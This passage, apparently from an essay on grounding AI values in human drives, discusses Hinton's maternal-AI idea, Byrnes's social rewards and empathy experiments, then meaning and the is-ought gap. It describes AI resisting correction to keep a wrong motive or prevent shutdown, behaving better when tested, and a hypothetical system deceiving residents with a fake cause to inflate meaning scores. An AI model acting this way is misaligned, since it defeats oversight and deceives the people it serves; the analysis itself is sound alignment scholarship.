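Hinton said he did not know how to do this technically. He has since repeated the proposal, including at a conference in Toronto, where he said people must make AIs "care more about us than they do about themselves". BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* reports that he thinks only such AIs could protect people from rogue ones, and that he called the idea the best he could do so far.

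In October 2026, he discussed systems that can rewrite their own code. A mother whose baby cries at night may wish she could sleep, but she would not want to lose the instinct that wakes her, because she knows the baby would suffer. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) reports his conclusion that a caring AI would likewise choose to keep caring.

This is plausible because an agent judges a proposed change by the motives it has at the time. But, as with Castiglione Ferrari's machine, the AI would also refuse to give up a wrong motive. In the same talk, Hinton warned of a "Volkswagen effect", in which a system recognises a test and behaves better during it, as the company's cars did in emissions tests. If an AI did this, developers might not discover a wrong motive until the AI was already protecting it.

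The comparison with mothers is also weaker than it first appears. A baby can get its mother out of bed by crying, but it has no say in larger decisions, such as where the family lives. Mothers' care is also conditional. In *Mother Nature* (1999), the anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy collected evidence that mothers in many societies have abandoned newborns when food or help was short. Harrison Dupré points out in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity* that many women feel no immediate bond with their baby and develop one over time. An engineer trying to copy "the maternal instinct" would therefore have to decide which mother's behavior to copy, and in what circumstances.

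### LeCun's guardrails

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called Hinton's idea a simplified version of his own. He wants developers to build AI systems that can act only to achieve the objectives people give them, within fixed limits. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts"* quotes him as saying these limits would be "the AI equivalent of instinct or drives in animals and humans". He considers submission to humans and empathy the two most important. He would also add many simple rules. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* gives his example of a rule that a robot must not swing its arm near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife.

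The two proposals differ more than LeCun suggests, because Hinton expects submission to fail. LeCun's two main limits can also conflict. If the smoker orders another carton of cigarettes, submission is a reason to deliver it, but concern for her health is a reason to hesitate. LeCun would have to say which limit takes priority. A strict rule of submission would at least let the council switch the system off, which the motherly AI Hinton proposes might not allow.

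LeCun also observed that parental instincts extend to other species. People look after helpless and cute animals, even ones they might otherwise eat. This is some evidence that care can extend beyond relatives, but it is less reassuring because people still eat many of these animals.

### Objections to an AI mother

The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that a mother's care depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. Boran (2026), in *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, adds that a machine could at best simulate caring, and that a simulation guarantees nothing once the incentives change.

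Research on animals partly supports Thagard. Emotion Researcher's *Brain Circuits for Parental Behavior and Love* explains that damage to certain core brain regions makes mother rats and sheep lose interest in their young. If care depends on dedicated circuits, we have little reason to expect a machine to care merely because it is intelligent. This does not show that only biological tissue can do what those circuits do. Residents who want a system to look after them need it to do so reliably, whether or not it feels anything. Boran's worry about incentives is therefore the more serious one, and it applies to any motive whose workings nobody can inspect.

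Boran also calls the metaphor sexist, because it treats care and self-sacrifice as women's natural work. Hinton could accept this and keep most of his argument. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has suggested that alignment researchers should learn from caregivers in general, including grandparents, babysitters and preschool teachers.

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li rejects the idea that AI should be like a mother to people. She told CNN in 2025 that AI should preserve human dignity and agency. Buntz (2026) reports in *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* that in August 2026 she described AI as a rapidly evolving tool and said that taking away people's agency makes problems worse. Li and Hinton disagree mainly about whether a very capable AI can remain a tool. People don't need a motherly AI if it can. If it can't, people would still stand to lose their dignity and agency,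 and Li would need another way to protect them.

Boran quotes Hinton as preferring AI mothers to AI assistants because "you can't fire your mother". With an AI mother, the residents would lose the ability to have the council replace the system, even if they had good reasons to want a different one.

A system can also care too much about safety. A mother is right to keep a toddler away from the stairs, but not to restrict her daughter in the same way at thirty. An overprotective AI might take away a smoker's cigarettes and sell her motorcycle. According to BetaKit, Hinton said in one of his slides that the AI should want people "to be happy and to realize their full but rather limited potential". Wanting people to realize their potential is better than only protecting them, but the AI would presumably judge what that potential was. Good parents avoid this problem partly by expecting their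 children to grow up and take over the decisions, whereas in Hinton's picture people never catch up with the AI.

### Byrnes's two social rewards

None of these proposals specifies what a programmer would have to write. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, has worked on that question for years. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he assumes that somebody has built an AI that learns like the human brain, and asks what its innate rewards should be. He thinks this situation would probably end in human extinction, and is looking for plans that might improve the odds.

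Byrnes starts from a theory of the brain that Asterisk magazine describes in detail. In this theory, one part of the brain, mainly the cortex, learns a model of the world and makes plans. An older part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains fixed instincts and sends out rewards, but it does not represent concepts such as "colleague" or "respect". Byrnes proposes that certain circuits learn to predict the older part's reactions from a person's thoughts, and so connect innate rewards to ideas that evolution could not have specified in advance.

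Two of the rewards matter most for his plan:

- *Sympathy Reward* makes it pleasant to think that a friend is feeling good, and unpleasant to think that the friend is suffering.
- *Approval Reward* works in the same way, but only when the friend is thinking about oneself. It makes people want their friends to like and admire them.

Approval Reward also works with an imagined audience. A boy who tidies his room may feel good because he imagines his faraway grandmother approving. Byrnes thinks this grows into pride and a self-image. People also have reversed versions of both rewards, which make them enjoy an enemy's pain and pick fights, and Byrnes would leave these out of a machine.

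A machine driven only by Sympathy Reward would try to give people as much pleasure and as little displeasure as possible. Ordinary life is an inefficient way to do this. A powerful system could achieve its goal more fully by strapping everyone to a table with a heroin drip, or by replacing humanity with whatever could feel the most pleasure. It would also have a reason to prevent anyone from stopping it.

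Approval Reward could restrain the machine because people do not admire those who drug others against their will. A machine that took pride in being honest and respecting people's wishes would find the plan repellent. This pride depends on how the machine acts, so a good result achieved in a shameful way would not satisfy it.

The two rewards then have to be in balance. Byrnes argues that very strong sympathy would overwhelm everything else and very weak sympathy would do nothing, so some range in between should work. He does not know where it lies. A simple calculation suggests that it may also move. Suppose that drugging the town adds *G* units of pleasure and costs the machine 40 units of pride, and that *s* is the strength of its sympathy. The machine will do it if

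s × G > 40

If a crude drug adds 40 units, the machine refuses as long as *s* is below 1. If better technology adds 4,000 units, it refuses only if *s* is below 0.01. A setting that was safe in the laboratory could therefore become unsafe as the machine grew more capable, unless its shame grew with the scale of its actions.

### Whom the machine counts, and who can catch it

A machine with these rewards must also recognise whose feelings count. It will be as indifferent to the people it leaves out as most people are to bacteria, but if it includes too much, it may spend the town's money on the welfare of teddy bears. Animals draw this boundary in different places. According to Emotion Researcher, a mother rat is attracted to pups in general, while a mother sheep is ultimately attracted to a particular lamb. A system that formed attachments as sheep do might look after the residents it had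 known from the start and ignore newcomers.

Byrnes suggests programs that detect human faces and voices, so that the machine pays attention to people. He is inclined to tune it to care about people and not animals, and to let animals benefit from people's concern for them. Many residents would want more than that for animals. Byrnes also thinks that people often avoid empathising when it would be unpleasant, as some of the women watching Elaine did when they could leave. A machine that found suffering unpleasant might similarly learn not to regard the sufferer as a person, a problem that no detector can solve.

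Great power could also weaken an AI's reasons to behave well. Byrnes reports that when he is tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines being caught and feels ashamed. A machine that could deceive people with no risk of discovery might lose this restraint. If it wanted admiration, it could get more by altering people's brains than by acting admirably.

Byrnes sets out his reply as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist on his shoulders. The optimist points out that Byrnes minds lying even when the other person would not care, and does not mind annoying people when he is sure he is right. So he may be protecting his picture of himself as an honest man, and he can do that without an audience that has power over him. Byrnes concludes that some motives of this kind can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if they develop in the right way.

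Byrnes doubts that rewarding a machine with a particular person's approval is the right way to make it honest, because learning to seem honest is easier than learning to be honest. In a mild example of this from April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model flatter its users, and said that training on their thumbs-up ratings had probably contributed. Byrnes would rather start from a dislike of confusion. He thinks some people who hate being confused come to admire others who explain things clearly, and then take pride in being truthful themselves. He admits that this approach is convoluted and that he does not fully understand how the process works in people. He also worries about whether such motives would last as the machine learned more.

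### The argument that human kindness was an accident

In *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that kindness depends on details of human history that AI training does not repeat. On their account, early humans and their ancestors had to predict one another to tell friends from enemies. Brains are very complicated, but each individual already had one that worked much like everyone else's. Humans therefore evolved a shortcut, which is to predict what someone else feels by imagining themselves in the same position. They then feel some of what they imagine, so they wince when someone else drops a rock on his toe.

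An AI cannot take this shortcut, because it begins without toes, pain or a humanlike brain. It has to learn about people from the outside. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to the difference between a human arm and a robot arm, which works well without blood. A machine might predict people extremely well without feeling any pain when they are hurt.

They admit that the true history is probably more complicated and may have begun long before primates. Research on rats and sheep suggests that some care does have older roots, in circuits that draw mothers to their young and may not require imagining what another animal is thinking. That would make their history incomplete, but it would not give the machine a basis for care, because the machine lacks those circuits too.

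Language models also complicate the argument, because they learn from people's accounts of their own pain and use the same network to continue a stranger's story as to describe themselves. A model's representations of itself and of others may therefore overlap somewhat, even without a shared kind of body. It is an open question whether this overlap would lead the model to care about others. Yudkowsky and Soares think it very unlikely that universal kindness would simply appear in a system trained to predict text and solve problems.

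Their argument is strong against anyone who expects intelligence to bring kindness, but much weaker against Byrnes, who proposes to build the mechanism deliberately. They accept that this is possible in principle, but think it would take decades of work and many attempts, and that a failure with a superintelligent system would leave nobody alive to try again.

### Experiments with artificial empathy

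Researchers have begun to build simple forms of empathy into AI systems. In 2019, Bart Bussmann, Jacqueline Heinerman and Joel Lehman built a program that evaluates another agent's situation by its own standards, as if the two had changed places, and gives the result some weight in its decisions. In two small grid worlds, this reduced the harm it did to others. The method depends on both agents having similar goals. A system with no craving for nicotine, for example, would learn little about a smoker by evaluating her situation as if it were its own.

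In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man compared understanding a partner's condition with sharing it. Their agents had to keep an internal state, such as their energy, near a healthy level. In one task, an agent with food could pass some to a partner who had no other way to get it. Some agents could see how hungry the partner was, while for others the partner's condition directly affected their own. In all three of the study's simple worlds, helpful behaviour appeared only when the partner's condition affected the agent's own.

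A simplified version shows why. Suppose that giving food away costs the agent *C* units of comfort and gains its partner *B* units, and that a fraction *c* of the partner's comfort carries over to the agent. The agent does better by giving if

cB > C

This has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with the strength of the connection, *c*, in place of relatedness. Designers can choose *c*, so Hendrycks's point that people and machines share no genes does not rule out help from machines. But the agent helps because its partner's hunger makes the agent itself worse off. If it could cut the connection, it could avoid that harm without helping, like the women who could stop watching Elaine. Yoshida and Man's worlds were also tiny, and nobody knows whether a similar connection would work between a language model and a person.

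In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024), Marc Carauleanu and colleagues at the company AE Studio wrote pairs of nearly identical prompts, one about a language model and the other about somebody else. They then trained the model to make its internal activity more alike for the two prompts. They reasoned that it would be harder for a model to deceive others if it represented them much as it represents itself.

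In the main test, a burglar wants the more expensive of two items and asks the model which room to try. The share of deceptive answers fell sharply in all three models:

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% | 17.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 9.3% |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 2.7% |

The models' general abilities declined only slightly. These are large effects from a small amount of training, but the test measured honesty rather than concern. The honest answer tells the burglar where the valuables are, and a model that cared about their owner might well have lied. The models also only had to name a room, so the results are weak evidence about how a model would behave in a long conversation where it could gain something by deceiving someone. Too much overlap would also be harmful, because a system that confused the smoker's wishes with its own would stop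 asking her what she wanted.

Making a model sound caring is much easier, but it can make the model less accurate. In 2025, Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Hafner and Luc Rocher trained five language models to give warmer and more empathetic answers, and tested them on factual and medical questions. The warmer models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals', depending on the task. They were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief, especially when the user sounded sad. If the smoker told a warmer model that she was having a terrible week and that a few cigarettes a day do no harm, it would be more likely to agree with her.

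## Meaning

Of the four drives, meaning had the weakest support in psychologists' lists. Psychologists who study meaning disagree about whether people have a drive to find it or only judge from time to time how much of it their lives contain. The difference matters to the council because its system can satisfy hunger only by getting food to people, but it can raise a resident's judgement of her life either by improving her life or by misleading her about it.

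### Coherence, purpose and significance

Martela and Steger, in *The three meanings of meaning in life*, distinguish three things that researchers call meaning. *Coherence* is the sense that one's life is comprehensible. *Purpose* is a sense of direction, which comes from having central goals. *Significance* is the sense that one's life has value and is worth living.

A retired bus driver may have only some of these. He understands how his life led to where he is and thinks it is worth living because of his grandchildren, but he has nothing in particular he wants to get done. A gambler trying to win back his savings has a purpose but may think it is worthless.

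Questionnaires often combine several aspects of meaning. Sameer, Eid and Veenhoven (2023) point out in *Perceived meaning of life and satisfaction with life* that the Purpose in Life test also includes questions about despair and thoughts of suicide, so a low score may reflect depression. *Meaning Is About Mattering* treats people's overall rating of meaning as a judgement and examines what they base it on. It recommends paying more attention to mattering, the sense that one's existence makes a difference, which is close to significance.

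### Frankl's will to meaning

Viktor Frankl, an Austrian psychiatrist who survived Auschwitz, argued that people have a basic will to meaning. He thought that Sigmund Freud had overrated the desire for pleasure and Alfred Adler had overrated the desire for power, and that people often chase pleasure or power because they have failed to find meaning. In *Man's Search for Meaning* (1946), he recalled two fellow prisoners who had given up on life until one remembered the child waiting for him abroad and the other remembered a series of scientific books that only he could finish. These cases are good evidence that a purpose can keep someone going, but they don't establish that everyone has an inborn drive to look for one.

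Sameer and colleagues deny that there is such a drive. In a Dutch survey they cite, 20 per cent of people agreed that the meaning of life did not interest them very much, yet these people rated their satisfaction with life at 7.47 out of 10, only slightly below everyone else. They also doubt that a sense of meaning helped early humans survive, and observe that people feel its absence less sharply than hunger or loneliness. They suspect that the question of meaning is a by-product of self-awareness, because creatures clever enough to know that they exist will sometimes wonder why they do.

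The Dutch survey is weaker evidence than it looks, because a person can find her life meaningful without being interested in the topic of meaning. The survey does count against Frankl's stronger claim that everyone searches for meaning. Sameer and colleagues also define a need as something required for survival. Under a broader definition, in which a need is anything whose lack harms a person, people could need meaning without an inborn drive towards it.

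Other psychologists derive meaning from more familiar needs. Martela, Ryan and Steger (2018) start with autonomy, competence and relatedness, the three needs of self-determination theory, and add beneficence, the sense of doing good for others. They asked whether satisfying these four explains why cheerful people tend to find their lives more meaningful. In an experiment on belonging, Stillman, Baumeister and colleagues (2009) had participants play a computer game in which the other players stopped throwing them the ball. The excluded players then rated their lives as less meaningful.

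These accounts are probably incomplete. The experiment shows that belonging is one source of meaning, but a hermit may have another, and an accountant who is popular, skilled and helpful can still wonder whether his work is worth doing. If the accounts were complete, the council could take meaning off its list and promote friendship, skill, freedom and helpfulness instead.

### The fear of death in the laboratory

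Terror management theory, which Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon proposed in 1986, traces meaning to the desire to survive. People want to live, as other animals do, but they also know that they will die. According to the theory, this knowledge would terrify them if they did not believe in something that outlasts them, such as a religion or a nation, and see themselves as valuable members of it. Meaning would then be a way of coping with the knowledge that they will die.

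The theory predicts that people who have just thought about their own death will defend their culture more strongly. In a 1994 experiment, some American students wrote about their own death and others wrote about a neutral topic. All then judged an essay that praised the United States and one that criticised it. Greenberg and colleagues reported that writing about death strengthened the preference for the essay that praised the country.

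*Many Labs 4* (2019) repeated this experiment in 21 laboratories with 2,220 participants and could not reproduce the result, with or without the original researchers' involvement. Defenders of the theory objected that the team had departed from its registered plan by including laboratories with too few participants. Bayesian Spectacles' *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* reports that a reanalysis tried many ways of selecting the data, and most gave evidence against the effect. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* describes two more failed replications, with 101 participants in Norway and 784 in the United States.

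One part of the theory did better in a test by 22 laboratories in 11 countries. Rife et al. (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, found that reminding people of death made them think about it, based on 3,447 participants. This supports only the first step in the argument, since such thoughts might not affect anyone's loyalties. The reminders also worked better without a delay, whereas the theory says that people first suppress thoughts of death, which return later.

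The large replications leave the theory without its best-known experimental support. Its supporters can still cite more than 800 published studies of reminders of death, according to Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025), but the replications deserve more weight because journals long preferred positive results. The replications did not test the broader idea that mortality is one reason people care about meaning, so that may still be true.

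### Meaning and satisfaction in 132 nations

If the council measured only satisfaction, it could miss differences in meaning. Oishi and Diener (2014), in *Residents of Poor Nations Have a Greater Sense of Meaning in Life*, found that people in rich countries rated their lives much higher than people in poor countries did, but people in poor countries were more likely to report meaning. They used a 2007 Gallup survey of more than 140,000 people in 132 countries. Participants rated their lives on a ladder from the worst possible life to the best possible, and answered the question "Do you feel your life has an important purpose or meaning?"

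Religion partly explained why people in poorer countries found more meaning in life, even after Oishi and Diener controlled for education, birth rates and individualism. The Association for Psychological Science's *Residents of Poorer Nations Find Greater Meaning in Life* reports that richer countries also had higher suicide rates.

Within countries the pattern is the reverse. Sameer and colleagues found an average correlation of +0.36 between individuals' sense of meaning and their satisfaction, compared with −0.33 between the averages of nations. Both can be true. Suppose that in a rich and a poor country each extra point of satisfaction goes with half a point more meaning, but that religion adds three points of meaning in the poor one:

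rich country: meaning = 4 + 0.5 × satisfaction
poor country: meaning = 7 + 0.5 × satisfaction

If average satisfaction is 7 in the rich country and 4 in the poor one, average meaning is 7.5 in the rich country and 9 in the poor one. The less satisfied country has more meaning, although within each country the more satisfied people see more meaning in their lives. Even within a country the link is weak. A correlation of 0.36 means that differences in one measure account for about 13 per cent of the differences in the other, so many residents of the town will score high on one and low on the other.

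Asking only one question about meaning is a serious limitation. The question does not separate purpose from significance, and the answers may depend on how each language translates "meaning". *Today* quotes the researchers as saying that the "overwhelming majority" of people in poor nations answered yes, so the question can hardly distinguish people with some purpose from those devoted to a cause. Oishi and Diener wanted to repeat the study with fuller measures. *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* described it as the only known comparison of meaning across so many countries as of 2022.

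*The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) later reported on 202,898 people in 22 countries. Participants rated how worthwhile they found the things they did, and how far they agreed with the statement "I understand my purpose in life". Meaning was again lower in richer countries, but the relation between wealth and satisfaction depended on the question. Using the same data, *Exploring associations of three evaluative subjective wellbeing measures* found that national income had a correlation of 0.58 with answers to the ladder question but only 0.05 with answers about satisfaction with life.

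The difference is easy to see in six of the countries that *Mapping Demographic Variations in Purpose and Meaning Across the World* places near the top for meaning and purpose:

| Country | Meaning and purpose (rank of 22) | Satisfaction with life | Ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Mexico | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Philippines | 4 | 5 | 14 |
| Egypt | 5 | 3 | 21 |
| Nigeria | 7 | 16 | 17 |
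| Kenya | 8 | 20 | 19 |

Meaning and satisfaction diverge on both questions in Kenya and Nigeria, but only on the ladder question in Egypt. VanderWeele and colleagues warn against treating such orderings as exact rankings, because people in different countries may understand the questions and scales differently. They also do not claim that wealth destroys meaning. Still, an AI system told to maximise reported meaning might raise its score faster by encouraging religion than by repairing houses.

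### The experience machine and an invented cause

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked. Someone floating in its tank would believe she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in for life because they want to do things, not just experience doing them.

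Some people may refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine only because they prefer the life they know. In 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine that their present lives were the simulation. Nearly half of those who were told nothing about their real lives wanted to stay in the machine. This weakens Nozick's argument as a proof that reality always matters more than experience. But about half chose to leave a life they knew for an unknown one, which is hard to explain if only experience matters to them.

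The problem with specifying meaning as a *feeling* is that the machine could produce it, and so could a drug that gave residents a warm sense of importance. The council could instead specify a *belief*, requiring residents to think that their lives serve some purpose. The machine would produce that belief too, though the drug might not.

An AI would not need a machine either. Suppose the town's system has to raise residents' answers to the statement about understanding their purpose. It asks 200 lonely residents to record the wind and cloud each morning, and falsely tells them that fishing boats on a distant coast depend on their readings. The system deletes the readings and writes grateful letters from imaginary captains. The residents get up early and compare notes, and their average answer rises from 4 to 8.

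This is better than the experience machine in one way, because the residents really do walk up the hill and some of them make friends. But they wrongly believe they are keeping sailors safe. Under a specification based on feeling or belief, the project would be a complete success. The council would object only if it cared about meaning as a *fact* about a life, which depends on what the person really does and whether it is worth doing.

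A purely factual specification has its own difficulty. Franz Kafka asked a friend to burn his unpublished novels, which readers have treasured for a century. A system designed only around achievements could arrange a life of great importance for a resident who found it empty. The philosopher Susan Wolf argues in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010) that for a life to have meaning, a person must love what she does and it must be worthy of love. In 1970, Richard Taylor had imagined the gods giving Sisyphus, condemned to roll a stone uphill for ever, a drive to roll stones, and thought that his life would then have meaning for him. On Taylor's view, the town's system could give residents meaning by changing what they want. Wolf's view rules this out if the new pursuit is worthless, but someone would have to judge which pursuits are worthwhile.

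### When the AI supplies the result

The obvious improvement is to find the lonely residents a real cause, which an honest system could do by matching them to the plenty of work the town needs done. But as the system becomes more capable, less of that work will need people.

Nozick anticipated this too. Besides the experience machine, he imagined a result machine, which would produce in the world any result a person wanted to produce. The results would be real, but she would not have brought them about herself.

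Suppose that a retired teacher has spent twelve years compiling a dictionary of the town's dying dialect, and that the system could finish a better one overnight. What her work adds to the world is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it:

contribution = result with her work − result without it

If her dictionary would have a quality of 80 and no other would exist, she contributes 80. Once the system has published one with a quality of 95, finishing hers may add almost nothing. The dialect is then better recorded than she could have managed, but she has lost the work that gave her mornings a purpose.

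She might carry on for the pleasure of the work, but people also seem to want their work to achieve something. In 2008, Dan Ariely, Emir Kamenica and Dražen Prelec paid students to assemble Lego figures, with the fee falling for each additional figure. Students whose figures stayed on the desk built about 11 on average. Those who watched the experimenter take each one apart for reuse built about 7, for the same task and pay. The study was small, and assembling toys is very different from a life's work, but the result fits the common experience that pointless effort is discouraging.

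People still play chess, decades after computers began to beat the best players. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles, and suggested that in a perfect world games might be all that remained to do. This is some comfort for climbers and chess players, whose goals always included making the climb or winning the game themselves, but less for a nurse who finds meaning in her work because her patients need her.

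The council also cannot simply tell the system to hold back. A mother caring for a sick child wants the child well and would take a cure from anybody, so the system should supply one at once. It could offer to check the teacher's spellings and leave the rest of the dictionary to her. But the last fluent speakers of the dialect are in their eighties and would like to see it finished before they die. To choose between their claim and hers, the council has to compare the value of a finished dictionary with the value of her making it, and a higher score for reported meaning gives it no way to do that.

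### A judgement about what is worth doing

A newborn wants milk without judging that milk is good. People can likewise fear death or feel for a crying child without any view about what is valuable. Purpose can involve almost as little judgment, since a person may pursue a goal she has never examined. Significance does involve a judgment of value. A woman who finds the dictionary she is compiling significant thinks it is worth compiling, and if someone convinced her that it was worthless, she would probably stop finding it significant.

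Meaning is a poor basis for specifying human values. To promote meaning as more than a feeling or a belief, the system must first distinguish causes worth serving from trivial or cruel ones, which requires the account of value that meaning was supposed to provide.

A defender can answer that the system needs no theory of its own, because it can leave the judgement to each resident and make sure she knows the facts. This works for the weather readings, since the residents would hardly have climbed the hill if they had known about the boats. But it fails when a well-informed resident finds his purpose in something vicious. Suppose a man has never felt so alive as he has since he began a campaign to drive an immigrant family out of the town. The council could stop him in the name of survival if he threatened their lives, but if he only wanted the shops and the school to turn them away, the council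 would need a principle of fairness, which is not one of its four drives.

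## Do drives tell an AI what it ought to do?

The man campaigning against the immigrant family is acting on a drive that is probably as old and common as empathy. According to Premise 3, the AI should promote whatever satisfies the basic drives. If hostility to outsiders is one of these drives, the town's system would have to count his satisfaction in the campaign's favour. Before the council gives its system a list of drives, it needs to know how a fact about human nature could justify an instruction.

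### From "is" to "ought"

In the third book of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), David Hume complained that writers on morality start with statements about what is and suddenly move to statements about what ought to be. He asked them to explain the step. Many philosophers take him to mean that facts alone never entail an "ought", but Millgram (1997) points out in *Hume on Practical Reasoning (Treatise 463-469)* that the interpretation of the passage is controversial.

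The proposal about drives takes this step in a single sentence: "Humans are driven to X, so the AI should promote X." If X is revenge, the first half may well be true and the second half false. The argument becomes valid with one more premise:

1. Humans are driven to X.
2. The AI should promote whatever humans are driven to.
3. So the AI should promote X.

But the second line is premise 3 of the whole proposal, and no discovery in psychology or biology could establish it by itself. Hume's point means that somebody has to defend the premise as a moral claim, not that the premise is false.

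Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, consider a similar premise, that machines ought to have our values. They agree that this premise makes the argument valid, but object that most people cheat a little and machines that copied them would do harm. They also think the premise defeats itself, because people do not want all the values they observe in one another. These are good objections to inferring values from behaviour, but they are weaker if "values" means what people would defend on reflection, since few people who cheat on their taxes defend cheating.

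Another way to close the gap is to define "good" as "satisfying human drives", which leaves no step to explain. G. E. Moore tested such definitions in *Principia Ethica* (1903) with what philosophers call the open question. Someone who knows that expelling the family would satisfy a drive can still sensibly wonder whether it would be good, whereas someone who knows that a man is a bachelor cannot sensibly wonder whether he is unmarried. Moore put the same question to other definitions, including "what we desire to desire" and "what is more evolved", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*.

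His argument is not conclusive. People could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, even though it is. Goodness might likewise turn out to be the satisfaction of drives, even though the words differ in meaning. But anyone defending that view would need evidence for it, and nearly everyone calls the satisfaction of some drives bad, which is evidence against it.

### Copying people or starting from a norm

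Kim and colleagues distinguish two ways to align a machine. In *mimetic* alignment, the machine imitates something people do, such as their choices, survey answers or expressed values, so it would be as honest as the average person. In *anchored* alignment, designers tie the machine's behaviour to a normative concept that people value for its own sake, such as honesty, so it would be honest whether or not people were.

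Their main example of the risks of imitation is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Users sent it racist and misogynistic messages, it began to reply in kind, and Microsoft withdrew it. A robot wheelchair that learned from pedestrians did much better, and kept to the right as they did. But its designers had chosen well-behaved pedestrians, and on a crowded New York street it might have learned to jostle. In choosing whom it would copy, the designers had already made a judgement about how it should behave.

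The anchors that Kim and colleagues suggest include honesty, fairness, health, happiness and the right to physical security, none of which is a drive. Health and security are close to survival, but the paper lists them because they are worth having, not because people are driven to seek them. The paper therefore doesn't support basing a specification on drives, even though it also uses the word "anchor".

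It also has to say where the anchors come from. One source it proposes is a generalisation principle, which requires a person's reasons for acting to be consistent with the assumption that everyone with the same reasons acts the same way. Suppose a man steals a watch from an open display because he wants one and can get away with it. If everyone stole in those circumstances, the shop would lock up its watches and he could not get away with it, so his plan fails the test. Facts about people still matter. For example, whether a driver may push into a stream of traffic depends partly on whether local drivers expect it.

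The principle is less useful against the campaigner, who could accept that every town should turn outsiders away and still get what he wants. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), R. M. Hare called people who are consistent in this way fanatics, and conceded that logic alone could not refute them. Kim and colleagues' two further principles, respect for autonomy and the maximisation of welfare, would together probably condemn the campaign. But the council would first have to accept those principles, and drives would not give it a reason to.

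### Why keep empathy and drop revenge?

Revenge, dominance and hostility to outsiders are widespread too. For *Homicide* (1988), Martin Daly and Margo Wilson searched anthropologists' records of 60 societies and found signs of a desire for blood revenge in 57. In a 1971 experiment, Henri Tajfel and colleagues divided schoolboys into groups at random but told them the division reflected their taste in paintings. When the boys shared out money, they favoured their own group, and often accepted less money for their group if that put it further ahead of the other. Rank matters to people in every country the surveys of social motives covered.

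These motives, including revenge, meet the tests for a basic drive about as well as empathy does and better than meaning does. The council is surely right to include empathy and leave out revenge, but the reason can't be that empathy is a drive, because revenge is one too. The council must already be using some other standard, and that standard determines what the AI will promote.

One way to avoid this conclusion is to count every drive and let the totals decide. Revenge usually frustrates more than it satisfies, so it might drop out without any moral judgement. But suppose that 1,000 residents would each gain 1 unit of satisfaction if the immigrant family left, and that its five members would each lose 100:

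1,000 × 1 − 5 × 100 = +500

The system would expel the family. The council could refuse to count satisfaction that comes from harming others, but it would then be adding a moral rule from outside the drives, as it already did when it chose to count everyone's satisfaction equally.

Removing the ugly drives would not be enough either, because people can act well or badly on the same drive. The desire to see wrongdoers punished makes people report thieves and testify against violent neighbours, while love for a daughter can make a father bribe her examiner. The standard has to separate good ways of acting on each drive from bad ones, which is much harder than removing a few drives.

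### Where the standard might come from

One possibility is for an AI to follow people's desires about their own desires. A smoker may want a cigarette but also want not to be moved by that desire. Harry Frankfurt called the second want a *second-order desire* in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). He compared two drug addicts with equally strong cravings, one who hates his craving and one who is glad of it. An AI that followed second-order desires would help the first smoker quit and leave a contented smoker alone.

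This seems right for her, but Frankfurt was explaining what a person is, not what is morally good. The campaigner may be proud of his hatred and wish he felt it more strongly. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about a desire is only one more desire, so it is unclear why it should have more authority than the others. The council can use second-order desires to learn which drives a resident disowns in herself, but they are much less help in deciding what she may do to her neighbours.

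In *Natural Goodness* (2001), Philippa Foot based the standard on what a creature of a given kind needs. An oak with shallow roots is defective, because oaks need deep roots to stay upright. A wolf that eats with the pack but does not join the hunt is similarly defective. Humans need to be able to trust one another, so someone who breaks promises whenever it benefits them is defective too. If Foot is right, the council could learn what is good for people from facts about human life, and could reject cruelty without rejecting love.

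The difficulty is choosing which biological facts to rely on. Male lions that take over a pride often kill the cubs, which is normal for lions. Hostility to outsiders may be just as normal for humans. Foot's answer is that human good consists of more than survival and reproduction, and that people can recognise reasons for acting that animals cannot. This makes her view more humane, but it then depends mostly on those reasons, which biology does not supply.

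Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), relies on reflection instead. The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more and had grown up closer together, repeat the prediction, and act on the wishes that converged. The campaigner might well lose his hatred if he had grown up with the family next door.

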